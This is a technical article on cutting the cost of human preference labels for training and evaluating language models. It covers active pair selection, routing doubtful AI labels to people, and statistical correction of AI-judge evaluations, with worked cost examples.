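In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found large gains from choosing which responses to compare, but not from seeking out uncertain comparisons. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models, chose one pair and had an AI judge label it. They then used the labels to train an 8-billion-parameter language model and, separately, a reward model. The table shows improvements over the starting model in percentage points.

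| How they chose the pair | Language model, average of four tests | Reward model test |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best against worst, using random draws from the ensemble (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Always a large model against a small one | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs worked worse than choosing at random for training the language model and about as well for training the reward model, where the researchers treat differences below 2 points as noise. Rules that selected pairs with large gaps did best overall. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs. About two thirds of DeltaUCB's lead over random choice in the language model tests came from AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares responses, so people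 may see a smaller advantage.

For the last row of the table, Melikidze and colleagues used no labels and assumed that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote a better response than one with 0.6 billion. This worked slightly better for training the language model than any method that used paid judgments, but it worked badly for the reward model and with two alternative training methods. When the language model needs a clear contrast between responses, a developer may not have to pay a person to pick the better one.

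Shen and colleagues reached a different conclusion for reward models. They compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and D-optimal design gave the best and most stable results. It worked better with batches of 125 labels than with batches of 1,000. Smaller batches mean more frequent retraining, but their reward model took only minutes to retrain on 10,000 labels because it was a small network applied to stored representations of the responses.

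Shen and colleagues also found that the reward model learned more from labels when the answers being compared could come from different prompts. This may not save money when people do the labeling. The labels in the study came from another reward model, which could easily score each answer separately. A person would have to read two prompts and decide which answer served its own prompt better.

The quality of the uncertainty estimate also matters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active and random selection under several ways of estimating uncertainty. Active selection clearly beat random choice with an ensemble of networks and with two other methods. It did not with dropout, which takes little compute and switches off parts of a single network at random, and it only tied with random choice under the method the paper proposes.

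### Why the results differ

The two main results are compatible because they use different baselines. Asghari and colleagues measured their saving against offline training, while Oh and colleagues used a random baseline with full online training.

| Test | Compared with | Responses to choose from | How it estimates scores or uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Offline training | 16 from the current model | 100-member ensemble, updated every 64 labels | Same win rate with a tenth of the labels |
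| Oh and colleagues | Random pairs, also online | Several from the current model | The language model's own probabilities | Random choice ahead in 17 of 27 cases |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Random pairs from the same pool | 30 from different models | Ensemble, updated after each batch | Large-gap rules well ahead of random choice |
| Shen and colleagues | Seven other methods | 10 per prompt | Fisher information in the last layer | D-optimal design ahead |

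Part of the difference is probably due to the reward model, which Asghari and colleagues trained separately and updated continuously. They also tried updating the language model without a reward model, as Oh and colleagues did, and could not get competitive results. A language model early in training has seen few labels, so the score gaps implied by its probabilities may be a poor guide to which response people would prefer.

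The pool of responses matters too. Oh and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues both looked for large gaps in quality between responses, with opposite results. Thirty models of very different sizes produce responses with real differences in quality that a selection rule can detect. When one small model answers the same prompt several times, the responses are similar in quality, and the largest predicted gap among them may be mostly error.

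Published descriptions of the same selection rule can conflict. Several studies test a 2024 method by Muldrew and colleagues that ranks pairs by how certain the model is about the winner. Shen and colleagues and Oh and colleagues describe it as choosing the most certain pairs, but *CoAct* (2026) describes it as choosing the least certain. A developer comparing published results should check the formulas rather than rely on the method's name.

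The best rule also depends on how the developer will use the labels. A reward model has to predict many kinds of judgment, so it benefits from varied pairs with uncertain outcomes. Direct training on comparisons seems to benefit more from pairs in which one response is clearly better.

### Simulated labels and paid raters

Neither of the two main studies measured savings with paid human labelers. In the Google DeepMind experiments, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied both the training labels and the final win rates. Oh and colleagues used reward models and GPT-5 models for the same two purposes. The studies by Melikidze and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues also relied on model-generated labels.

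The simulated rater in the Google DeepMind study also chose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the same formula on which the system it was training was based. Real raters make careless mistakes and mistakes they share with other raters, and a selection rule may send them the pairs on which they make the most mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues found that human labels in their robotics tasks ranged from half as useful as simulated labels to equally useful, except in one task where they were better. They suggest that results in Atari games may have been weaker partly because contractors worked at uneven rates, so their labels bunched together in a few parts of the game. Online selection can have the same problem, because a burst of labels may arrive before the models have updated.

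Frequent updates can be practical with human labelers. At Skywork's pace of about 2,500 labels a week, a team would complete a batch of 64 roughly once every working hour. If the tenfold saving carried over to people, the team would need 20,000 labels instead of 200,000. It would finish in eight weeks instead of 80 and, at $2 a label, save $360,000. These estimates justify a proper test of whether the saving does carry over.

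Han and colleagues came closer to testing selection on human judgments by using 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had already collected from people. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 50% or 60% of these pairs, chosen either by their rule or arbitrarily. The rule led to higher win rates, as judged by GPT-4.1. On average, an arbitrary half of the pairs would include half of the rule's choices, so these results may understate how much the rule can help with a smaller budget. Because the labels already existed, the study couldn't test whether people took longer to judge the chosen pairs.

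### A test with a random arm

A developer can first run the same kind of replay on its own past labels. It hides the labels while the rule chooses a tenth of the pairs, then trains one model on those pairs and another on a random tenth. This requires no new judgments, and a rule that does no better than random selection in the replay is a poor candidate for a paid trial. The replay can't test online updating, because the responses are already fixed.

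For the paid trial, the developer should give each arm the same budget instead of buying the same number of labels. In an invented example, each arm has $20,000 and a random pair costs $2 to judge. Setting up active selection takes an engineer 40 hours at $100 an hour. The chosen pairs are harder, so each judgment takes 25% longer and costs $2.50. Extra responses and computing add $0.20 per label.

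- Random arm: $20,000 / $2 = 10,000 labels
- Active arm: ($20,000 − $4,000) / $2.70 = about 5,930 labels

Each actively chosen label has to be as useful as 1.69 random ones for the two arms to tie. With $200,000 per arm, the setup cost matters less and the figure falls to 1.38. A real tenfold gain would easily exceed both figures, but a 30% gain would lose money in either case.

The trial itself has five steps:

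1. Assign prompts to the two arms at random before the rule sees them.
2. Update the models equally often in both arms, so that only the choice of pairs differs.
3. Mix the pairs from both arms in the same raters' queues without marking which is which, and record how long each judgment takes.
4. Train at least three models on each arm's labels with different random seeds, and run standard capability tests on all of them to catch collapses.
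5. Have people compare the two arms' responses on new, randomly chosen prompts. About 780 judgments give an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 55% to 45%, which costs about $1,560 at $2 each.

The developer should not use the actively chosen pairs to estimate how accurate its reward model or its raters are. They were selected for being unusual, so the results will not represent ordinary use.

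Even if active selection wins, spending perhaps a tenth of later budgets on random pairs is still worthwhile. They provide a fair sample for measuring accuracy and show whether the rule keeps its advantage as the models change. They can also reveal mistakes that the whole ensemble shares, which a rule based on disagreement would miss.

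## Dividing training labels between people and AI raters

An AI rater can label every comparison in a pool for cents apiece. A developer that uses one has to work out where a human label would be better than the AI label it already has, rather than choose between a human label and no label.

### How AI labels enter training

The developer shows the AI rater a prompt, two responses and instructions for judging them. The instructions can be a single question, a page of guidelines like those human raters receive, or a list of written principles, as in Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI method. Lee and colleagues at Google had the rater write out its reasoning, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to answering "1" and "2". They trained the reward model on those probabilities, so a 60 to 40 verdict had less influence than a 95 to 5 one. The rest of the process matched RLHF.

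People can still judge the doubtful items, correct a sample of the AI labels or write reference answers. Li and colleagues at Tencent found that their AI rater picked the right response in 78% of pairs answering open questions, but in only 56% of maths pairs and 48% of multiple-choice pairs. When they gave it reference answers to check each response against, it was right in 80% of maths pairs and 82% of multiple-choice pairs. One reference answer could improve the labels on as many as 36 pairs for the same prompt.

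People can also label a seed set of examples for the AI rater, with mixed results. In the Google study, adding eight fixed examples to the instructions lowered the rater's agreement with people on summaries from 77% to 70%. Liu and colleagues at Skywork instead gave the rater human-labelled pairs similar to the one it was judging, which raised its agreement with careful human labels from 87% to 93% on objective questions and from 77% to 84% on subjective ones.

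### What a human label adds to an AI label

If a human label replaces an AI label, the average gain on a given type of item is:

gain = human accuracy − AI accuracy

Accuracy here means agreement with the most careful judgment available, such as that of an expert with plenty of time. If a person and the AI rater are each right 60% of the time on a type of difficult code, replacing the AI rater's labels with the person's changes many labels but makes the set no more accurate. A developer who looks only for items the AI rater often gets wrong may therefore waste money on items that people get wrong just as often.

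Liu and colleagues compared human and AI labels with their own carefully verified ones. AI raters working alone matched 75% of the verified labels on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. People working without AI tools matched 81% and 76%. Replacing AI labels with human ones would raise agreement by 6 points on objective questions and 13 on subjective ones. The annotators who produced the verified labels used search engines and chatbots, so the comparison may understate how accurate unaided people are.

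The best-known comparison of complete training runs, by Lee and colleagues, used Google's 2023 PaLM 2 models. They trained one model on human labels and another on AI labels, then had people compare each model's outputs with those of a baseline trained on neither.

| Task and measure | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the baseline | 71% | 73% | – |
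| Helpful dialogue: win rate against the baseline | 63% | 64% | – |
| Harmless dialogue: share of responses judged harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

The small differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant, and the models tied when compared head to head. The AI labels did better on harmlessness, even though the AI rater agreed with the human labels on only about 72% of pairs. Many of the disagreements probably came from poor or arbitrary human choices, since both responses in a pair are often equally safe.

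Agreement rates with people also didn't predict the final result well. A much smaller rater agreed with people on 63% of summary pairs, compared with 78% for the larger one, yet the model trained on its labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time. By the earlier (2q − 1)² rule for noisy labels, each of the smaller rater's labels is worth about a fifth as much as one of the larger rater's. This difference matters little when labels are plentiful and the learning curve is nearly flat, provided the errors are random.

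Lee and colleagues also tried training on human and AI labels together and saw no improvement over human labels alone. Banerjee and colleagues found much the same with the mixed purchases described earlier. This may be partly because the cheaper AI labels far outnumber the human ones. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, spending 90% of the budget on human labels still buys 14 AI-generated pairs for each human one. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the mixes that spent 99% on human labels had almost equal numbers of each. Neither study aimed its human labels at items the AI rater had got wrong, which Banerjee and colleagues suggest trying next.

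### Skywork's two-stage pipeline

Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, is the largest published example of targeting human labels this way. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, most of them written and labelled by AI models, and used a small number of human labels to decide which pairs to trust.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs:

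1. Annotators verified a set of pairs under a strict protocol. The researchers call these gold labels.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs, called silver, and tested it on the gold ones.
3. For each gold pair, they retrieved similar unverified pairs. They took eight if the reward model had got the gold pair wrong, four if it was right with 60% confidence and one if it was right with 90% confidence.
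4. A panel of AI models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs as examples, and the results went into the next round.

In this design, besides correcting one pair, a human label exposes a weakness in the reward model, brings in more pairs of the same kind and guides how the AI raters judge them.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs and involved no new human work. The researchers trained another reward model on the gold labels alone. They kept a pair if its existing label agreed with this model and with either the AI raters or the best reward model from the first stage. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

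People had verified fewer than 500,000 of those pairs, or under 2%. The annotators' weekly output, given earlier, suggests an even lower total of about 80,000 to 120,000 over the whole project, or less than 0.5% of the final set.

The team tested the value of this work on an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. This was the test mentioned earlier, in which 12 million uncurated pairs added almost nothing. The table shows average benchmark scores at the start and after eight rounds of the first stage. "Reversed" means that the team also trained on rejected pairs with their labels swapped.

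| Data | Seed set | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by AI only, with reversed pairs | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, with reversed pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

The better reward model also produced a better language model, which doesn't always happen. After reinforcement learning with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model, a Llama model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 when trained with Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter one.

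The gain depended on the information and tools annotators had. In a separate test of one round, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between the data samples. Giving them AI-written notes on what a good answer needed increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol, with search engines and chatbots, increased it to 3.2. Quick human judgments added little to what the AI raters already provided, so a developer with a fixed budget may do better to buy fewer, more carefully researched labels for this purpose.

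### Sending the doubtful items to people

Skywork used human labels mainly to guide AI raters. Other studies replace the AI's label with a person's on some items and keep the AI's label on the rest. Ding and colleagues, discussed below, credit this approach for preference data to a 2025 paper by Miranda and colleagues.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, looks for doubtful AI labels by training a reward model on the AI labels and checking where it disagrees with them. If most of the labels are right, the reward model learns the usual pattern, and labels that contradict it are likely to be mistakes. The method automatically reverses the labels with the strongest disagreement and sends those with the next strongest to people. It then retrains on the human labels and the least doubtful AI labels, and repeats.

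With human labels on 6% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the reward model's accuracy rose from 75% to 90%. With human labels on 7% of a set of summary comparisons, it rose from 79% to 88%. Language models trained on the resulting data beat their starting model 58% of the time on the first dataset and 62% on the second, compared with 56% and 60% for models trained entirely on human labels. When the same number of human labels went to randomly chosen pairs, the models won 53% and 60% of the time.

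The human labels needed extra weight to have this effect. Xu and colleagues repeated each one four times in the training data and left out the more doubtful AI labels. After five rounds of human labelling, accuracy on the Anthropic data reached 87.7% with these two steps, but rose only from 75.0% to 75.8% without them. This may be another reason why simply mixing human and AI labels has worked so badly.

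Xu and colleagues used labels already in the two datasets as their human labels. They first trained a reward model on these labels and reversed those that didn't match its predictions, 25% in one dataset and 20% in the other, to remove what they considered mistakes. A language model trained on the resulting labels performed better, so many of the reversed labels had probably been wrong. But the reversal also made the labels more consistent and easier for another reward model to learn. New labels from annotators would be messier, so 6% might not be enough.

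Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, give a formula for the expected benefit of a human label. Let p be the probability the AI rater gives to a particular user preferring response A, and μ the average probability from several stronger models:

expected gain = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

The gain is the expected squared error of the AI label if the stronger models were right. If the rater gives 90% and the stronger models average 30%, the gain is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57. If they all give 90%, it is 0.09. The developer can also give extra weight to people whose preferences the AI labels represent badly. Under one setting in the study, a user whose AI labels score 0.6 out of 1 for accuracy gets 4.25 times as much weight as one whose labels score 0.9.

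With human labels on 20% of comparisons, models trained under that setting closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on the true preferences. The users were synthetic personas, and the AI rater had only 4 billion parameters. A stronger rater would leave a smaller gap for human labels to close.

A separate AI critic can also find doubtful labels. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one model labels the items and another estimates the chance that each label is wrong. People would then review the labels most likely to be wrong, though the experiments used benchmark answers in place of human reviewers. The datasets covered image classification, text classification and questions about medical images. On most of them, models trained on the corrected labels came within 2 percentage points of those trained on human labels, and the method saved up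 to 90% of the human work. A critic from a different model family was usually better at finding errors than the labeling model was at finding its own.

*Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* (2024) argues that an item can deserve an expert because its label would teach the model a lot or because the model would get it wrong. The selection rules in the previous section are based on the first reason. But if the AI rater can label such a pair correctly, the reward model can learn just as much from the AI label for a few cents. The paper's method scores each item on both reasons and multiplies the scores, so the items most likely to reach an expert score highly on both. This beat the best existing method by 0.5% on film reviews and by nearly 5% on two harder tasks. Avoiding the model's errors contributed more than choosing informative items.

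| Study | Share labelled by people | Who the people were |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Under 2% of the final set | Fewer than 20 annotators with AI tools |
| Xu and colleagues | 6% to 7% | Stored human labels, a fifth to a quarter of them reversed |
| Lin and colleagues | As little as 10% | Benchmark answers |
| Ding and colleagues | 20% | Synthetic personas |

### A routing procedure

1. Sort the pool into types of item. An AI model can do most of this. Skywork's checkers agreed with AI-assigned categories 96% of the time, and with AI judgments of whether a question was objective 87% of the time.
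2. Draw a random sample of each type. For every sampled item, collect an AI label, an ordinary human label and a careful reference judgment.
3. Subtract AI accuracy from human accuracy to get the gain, and divide the price of a human label by the gain. The result is the cost of one extra correct label.
4. Send people the types with the lowest cost first, and stop when the cost exceeds what a correct label is worth.
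5. After each round of training, repeat the measurement on a new random sample that includes items the AI rater labelled alone.

The table applies the third step to an invented pool of 10,000 comparisons.

| Type | Items | AI rater right | Person right | Price of a human label | Cost per extra correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4,000 | 92% | 85% | $2 | No gain |
| Tone | 2,000 | 70% | 82% | $2 | $17 |
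| Factual questions | 3,000 | 85% | 93% | $4 | $50 |
| Medical advice | 1,000 | 75% | 95% | $15 | $75 |

AI labels alone would be right on 83.8% of the pool. With $10,000, the developer can have people judge all the tone comparisons and half the factual ones, which adds 360 correct labels and raises accuracy to 87.4%. Spending the same money on randomly chosen items would add only about 100 correct labels, partly because some of it would go to replacing AI labels on maths with less accurate human ones.

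The order changes if some errors matter more than others. Doctors add the most accuracy per label but come last because they are expensive. If a wrong label on medical advice does more than 4.5 times as much harm as one on tone, doctors should come first.

Routing can also work within a type of comparison. Suppose the AI rater gives low-confidence labels to 600 of the factual comparisons and gets 55% of them right, while people get 85%. On the other 2,400, it gets 92.5% right and people get 95%. An extra correct label from people then costs $13 among the low-confidence comparisons and $160 among the rest. Paying people to label the 600 low-confidence comparisons and all the tone comparisons costs $6,400, and the remaining $3,600 buys 240 labels from doctors. The total gain rises from 360 correct labels to 468.

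### When routing misses the errors

In this example, the AI rater makes 450 mistakes on the factual comparisons, including 180 on comparisons it was confident about. No person sees those 180, so the developer would know they existed only from the random sample in the fifth step.

Confident errors are often the most systematic. If an AI rater consistently prefers longer answers, a reward model trained on its labels will learn that length is good and agree strongly with the rater on pairs where it chose the longer answer. A method that looks for disagreement between the two will treat those labels as the most reliable. Xu and colleagues provide for people to check some of the high-confidence labels, but less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 of the 161,000 Anthropic comparisons. A sample that small would reveal a rater that had misunderstood the task but could easily miss an error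 affecting one pair in 200.

Skywork's second stage had a similar limitation. When people checked a random sample of its decisions, they agreed with 92% of the labels it reversed and 86% of those it kept. If the 86% rate held across all 26 million pairs, people would dispute about 3.6 million of them, at least seven times the number people had verified. Some of these disputes would be ordinary disagreement, since unaided people matched only 76% to 81% of the gold labels.

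One remedy is to give every item some chance of human review. Lin and colleagues describe a rule that makes this chance proportional to the estimated probability of error. An item with an estimated 2% chance of being wrong is then a tenth as likely to reach a person as one with 20%, whereas a fixed cut-off above 2% would never send it for review. But the proportional rule never selects an item that the critic gives a zero chance of being wrong, so a small, purely random sample is still necessary.

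Using several models offers limited protection when they share a bias. If the rater and all the stronger models wrongly give response A a 95% chance, the formula from Ding and colleagues puts the expected gain from asking a person at 0.05, so the pair would be among the last sent to a person, even though the label's actual squared error is 0.90.

Shared biases can also pass into the trained model. The rater at Tencent tended to reward detailed, well-presented answers even when they were wrong. After training on its labels, the language model won more human-judged comparisons with its earlier version, but the share of its answers that people found satisfactory fell by 4.6 percentage points. With the improved labels for maths and multiple-choice questions, among other changes, the share rose by 2.1 points. The test had only 240 prompts, so these changes amount to 11 fewer satisfactory answers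 in the first case and 5 more in the second. A developer who measured only win rates would have seen an improvement both times. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommend treating the judgments of trained human experts as the standard, because AI raters can pass on biases that training then amplifies.

Large savings on standard benchmarks may also shrink in practice. Many benchmark items are easy for an AI rater, and stored answers are equally reliable on easy and hard items. As with active selection, paid raters may be slower and less accurate on the items routed to them. If people in the factual example got 65% of the doubtful comparisons right instead of 85%, an extra correct label would cost $40 instead of $13. If each judgment also took twice as long and cost twice as much, that label would cost $80, and the doctors would be the better purchase. A developer should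 therefore base routing on the accuracy and price measured when people judge the doubtful items.

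## How many human labels it takes to check an AI rater

Developers also need labels to measure a finished model, for example to find what share of its medical answers are safe. AI ratings are as cheap for this as for training, but their errors do more harm. Training can tolerate random errors when labels are plentiful, but a lenient AI rater inflates the measured share of safe answers no matter how many answers it grades.

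*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers a rater that approves 90% of the responses people would approve and 30% of those they would reject. If people would approve 60% of a model's responses, the rater approves 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%. If the model improves so that people would approve 90%, the rater approves 84%. The raw ratings would then show an improvement of 18 points when the true improvement was 30.

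### Correcting AI ratings with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, removes this bias with a small number of human labels. The AI rater grades every response, and people grade a random sample. The developer measures the AI rater's average error on the sample, then corrects the overall result by that amount.

Suppose the AI rater approves 80% of 10,000 responses. People grade 500 of them and approve 74%, while the AI rater approves 81% of the same 500. The AI rater's approval rate on these is 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 80% minus 7 points, or 73%. The 500 human labels alone would have given 74%. The corrected estimate is more precise if the AI rater agrees with people often enough, because the difference between the two ratings of each response varies less than the human ratings do.

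Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, ask how many of the responses people should grade when both kinds of rating cost money. Their estimate is:

estimate = average over all responses of [G + (H − G) × ξ / π]

G is the AI rating and H is the human rating, each 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. π is the probability that a response goes to a person, and ξ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

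Dividing by π lets each human label stand in for the responses people didn't see. Suppose the AI rater wrongly approves five bad responses and π is 20%, so a person checks one of them on average. The four unchecked responses count as 1 each, and the checked one counts as 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.2 = −4. The total is zero, which is the correct number of good responses. The estimate is right on average no matter how biased the AI rater is, although a worse rater makes it less precise.

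### The best share of human labels

Let V be the variance of the human ratings, M the average squared difference between the AI and human ratings, and T the number of responses. A human label costs c_h and an AI rating c_g. The expected squared error of the estimate and its cost are:

error = (V − M + M / π) / T

cost = T × (c_h × π + c_g)

Multiplying the two cancels T and gives the cost of reaching any given precision:

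error × cost = c_h × M + c_g × (V − M) + c_h × π × (V − M) + c_g × M / π

Only the last two terms depend on π. One rises with π because human labels cost money, and the other falls because more human labels give a better correction. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best share of responses for people to label:

π = √( (c_g / c_h) × M / (V − M) )

Suppose a human label costs $5, an AI rating costs $0.05, and people would approve half the responses. V is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With yes-or-no ratings, each disagreement has a squared difference of 1, so M is the share of responses on which the AI rater and people disagree.

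At 80% agreement, M is 0.20 and the best share is √(0.01 × 0.20 / 0.05) = 20%. Reaching a standard error of 2 percentage points with human labels alone would take 625 responses and cost $3,125. With the AI rater, the developer needs 2,625 responses, and people label 525 of them. The total cost is $2,756, only 12% less.

At 90% agreement, M is 0.10 and people label about 8% of the responses. The developer needs 281 human labels, and the total cost falls by half, to $1,575.

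The method stops helping when M is about as large as V, which in this example happens at roughly 75% agreement. The required agreement is higher when people mostly give the same answer. If they approve 90% of responses, V is 0.09, and the AI rater must agree with them more than 91% of the time to save any money.

### Asking for a probability

An AI rater that is right 75% of the time provides some information, but its answers are of no use in the formula. A yes or no expresses more certainty than the rater's accuracy justifies, and every wrong answer counts as a full error of 1.

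The developer can fix this by replacing the rater's yes or no with a calibrated probability, meaning that people approve 80% of the responses to which the rater gives 80%. Suppose a rater is right 80% of the time whichever answer it gives. The developer can record each yes as 0.8 and each no as 0.2. M then falls from 0.20 to 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. People label 13% of responses instead of 20%, and the saving rises from 12% to 26%, even though the rater is no more accurate than before. A rater that is right 75% of the time now saves 16% instead of nothing.

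Probabilities help more when they separate easy responses from hard ones. Suppose the rater is right 95% of the time on half the responses and 65% on the other half, which still averages 80%. With calibrated probabilities, M falls to 0.1375 and the saving reaches 35%.

The developer can then also have people label the hard responses more often. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the chance of a human label should be proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, u, with a maximum of 100%:

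π(x) = γ × √u(x)

A response with four times the expected squared error should therefore go to a person twice as often. For a calibrated probability g, the expected squared error u is g × (1 − g), which is 0.0475 for the easy responses in this example and 0.2275 for the hard ones. The constant γ depends on prices and on the rater's overall accuracy, and is about 0.30 here. People label 6.5% of the easy responses and 14% of the hard ones, which saves 42%.

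| AI rater | Share people label | Human labels | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 625 | $3,125 | – |
| 80% agreement, yes or no | 20% | 525 | $2,756 | 12% |
| 80% agreement, same confidence on every response | 13% | 430 | $2,311 | 26% |
| 80% agreement, confidence of 95% or 65% | 11% | 375 | $2,044 | 35% |
| The same, with hard responses labelled more often | 10% on average | 331 | $1,814 | 42% |
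| 90% agreement, yes or no | 8% | 281 | $1,575 | 50% |

Overconfidence makes this last refinement risky. If the rater gives a response a 99.9% chance of approval, the formula sends it to a person less than 1% of the time. If a person sees it and rejects it, the correction gets a weight of about 106 and lowers the estimate by 3.3 points, more than the standard error the developer was aiming for. Angelopoulos and colleagues find that errors in the uncertainty estimates do little harm as long as the rater isn't overconfident on responses it gets wrong. A minimum labelling rate, such as 5%, would limit the weight of any one correction to 20.

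### Why human labels rarely fall by more than half

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if an AI rater is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of removing the rater's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This holds even if AI ratings are free and unlimited.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose people would approve 90% of a new model's responses, and the AI rater agrees with people on 90% of them. At best, it catches every bad response, which is 10% of the total, and wrongly rejects an equal number of good ones. Its approvals are then always right, but its rejections are right only half the time. All the remaining uncertainty lies in the 20% of responses it rejects, where the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25:

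- Variance without the AI rater: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- Variance left after the AI rating: 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05

The developer still needs 0.05 / 0.09 = 56% of the human labels. If the model and the rater are both right 99% of the time, the figure is 50.5%. It is much higher for a rater that splits its mistakes evenly between approving bad responses and rejecting good ones. At 90% agreement, the developer then needs 80% of the labels.

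The share of human labels still needed is generally at least 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the AI and human ratings. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better with yes-or-no ratings and a random human sample. They also show that ρ² is at most one half when the rater's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score.

An AI rater can agree with people often and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. If people would approve 95% of a model's responses, a rater that approved 95% of them at random would agree with people 90.5% of the time, and its average rating would be right. But its ratings would have zero correlation with people's, so the developer would need as many human labels as without the rater.

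The limit doesn't apply to the earlier example with 90% agreement. People approved only half of that model's responses, so the rater was much more accurate than the model. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to such cases. If the rater's error rate is a fraction ε of the model's, the number of labels can fall by a factor of at most 2 / ε. A rater with half the model's error rate could therefore cut the number of labels to a quarter at best.

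The proof also assumes that judging a response is about as hard as producing it. Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier, as it can be when checking a mathematical proof or running a program against tests. But the limit matters most when a developer is testing its newest model, because often the only models available as raters are older or equally capable. The limit also applies to people, so crowd raters can't replace more than half of the expert labels if their majority verdicts are less accurate than the model.

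Dorner and colleagues measured the largest possible savings in human labels on two benchmarks. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the savings exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and they were often far smaller. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot responses, the savings with GPT-4 as the rater came close to half for some models but never reached it. Using the rater's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers always increased the savings. With Llama 3.1 405B as the rater, this raised the savings to slightly more than half for Llama 3 70B, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

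Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same relationship to plan how many human reviews a study needs. If a study would need 200 human reviews without an AI rater, and AI ratings explain 70% of the variation in human ones (ρ² = 0.7), it needs 100 human reviews with 400 AI ratings and 65 with 2,000. It needs at least 60 human reviews however many AI ratings it has.

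### Savings in practice

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on 1,073 Chatbot Arena comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The version that labels hard items more often estimated the win rate with a typical error of 5 percentage points, using about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone would have required. But the expensive ratings came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, not from people, and the cheap ones came from a small Gemma model that the researchers had trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. The two models may therefore agree more than an AI rater and a person would.

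Another of their tests did use human labels, from people who had judged whether a question-answering system's answers were correct and supported by the text it cited. The AI rater was a language model with 11 billion parameters. Combining its ratings with human labels improved on human labels alone, but labelling the uncertain answers more often was hardly better than labelling all answers at the same rate, because the model's stated uncertainty varied too little between answers. The researchers also tried a version that was given the model's true error on each answer. It often did much better, so a rater whose stated uncertainty better matched its actual errors would save more human labels.

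To calculate the best labelling rate in this test, the researchers first had people label 200 examples. They did not need these initial labels in the Chatbot Arena test, because they took the settings from comparisons between other models. A developer who only needs an error of 5 points could skip the AI rater, because human labels alone reach that precision with at most 100 responses.

An AI rater can also make an estimate worse. In *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026), people labelled 10% of the items in two datasets, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rated all of them. The table shows how the AI ratings changed the effective sample size, which is the number of human labels that would give the same precision on their own.

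| AI ratings used | General helpfulness | Code comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities | +2% | −40% |
| Calibrated probabilities | +21% | +26% |
| Probabilities after adjusting the model's internal activations | +38% | +39% |

On the code comparisons, adding the raw AI ratings was as bad as discarding 40% of the human labels. Adding ratings hurts when their squared error is larger than the variance of the human answers, as with the yes-or-no rater below 75% agreement. Calibration turned the loss into a gain, but Lyu and colleagues used human labels from another 40% of each test set to do it, on top of the 10% sample and the labels they had used to train the adjustment. So the net saving is smaller than the table shows unless the developer can reuse the calibration for many tests.

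*The RAT* (2026) reports a less disappointing result. It supplemented 200 human-labelled examples from a system that looks up documents before answering with ratings from GPT-4o-mini. The AI rater approved so many bad answers that even a large number of its ratings couldn't replace a modest number of human labels.

A developer with few human labels can gain some precision by accepting a little bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to set a plausible range for the AI rater's error rates, then rules out estimates that would require rates outside it. In estimates of how often a model gave unsafe responses, this method's mean squared error was about 9% lower than that of the best existing methods. When human labels were scarcest, grouping responses by the rater's confidence and applying the method to each group reduced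 the error by more than 30%.

### Reusing human labels across models

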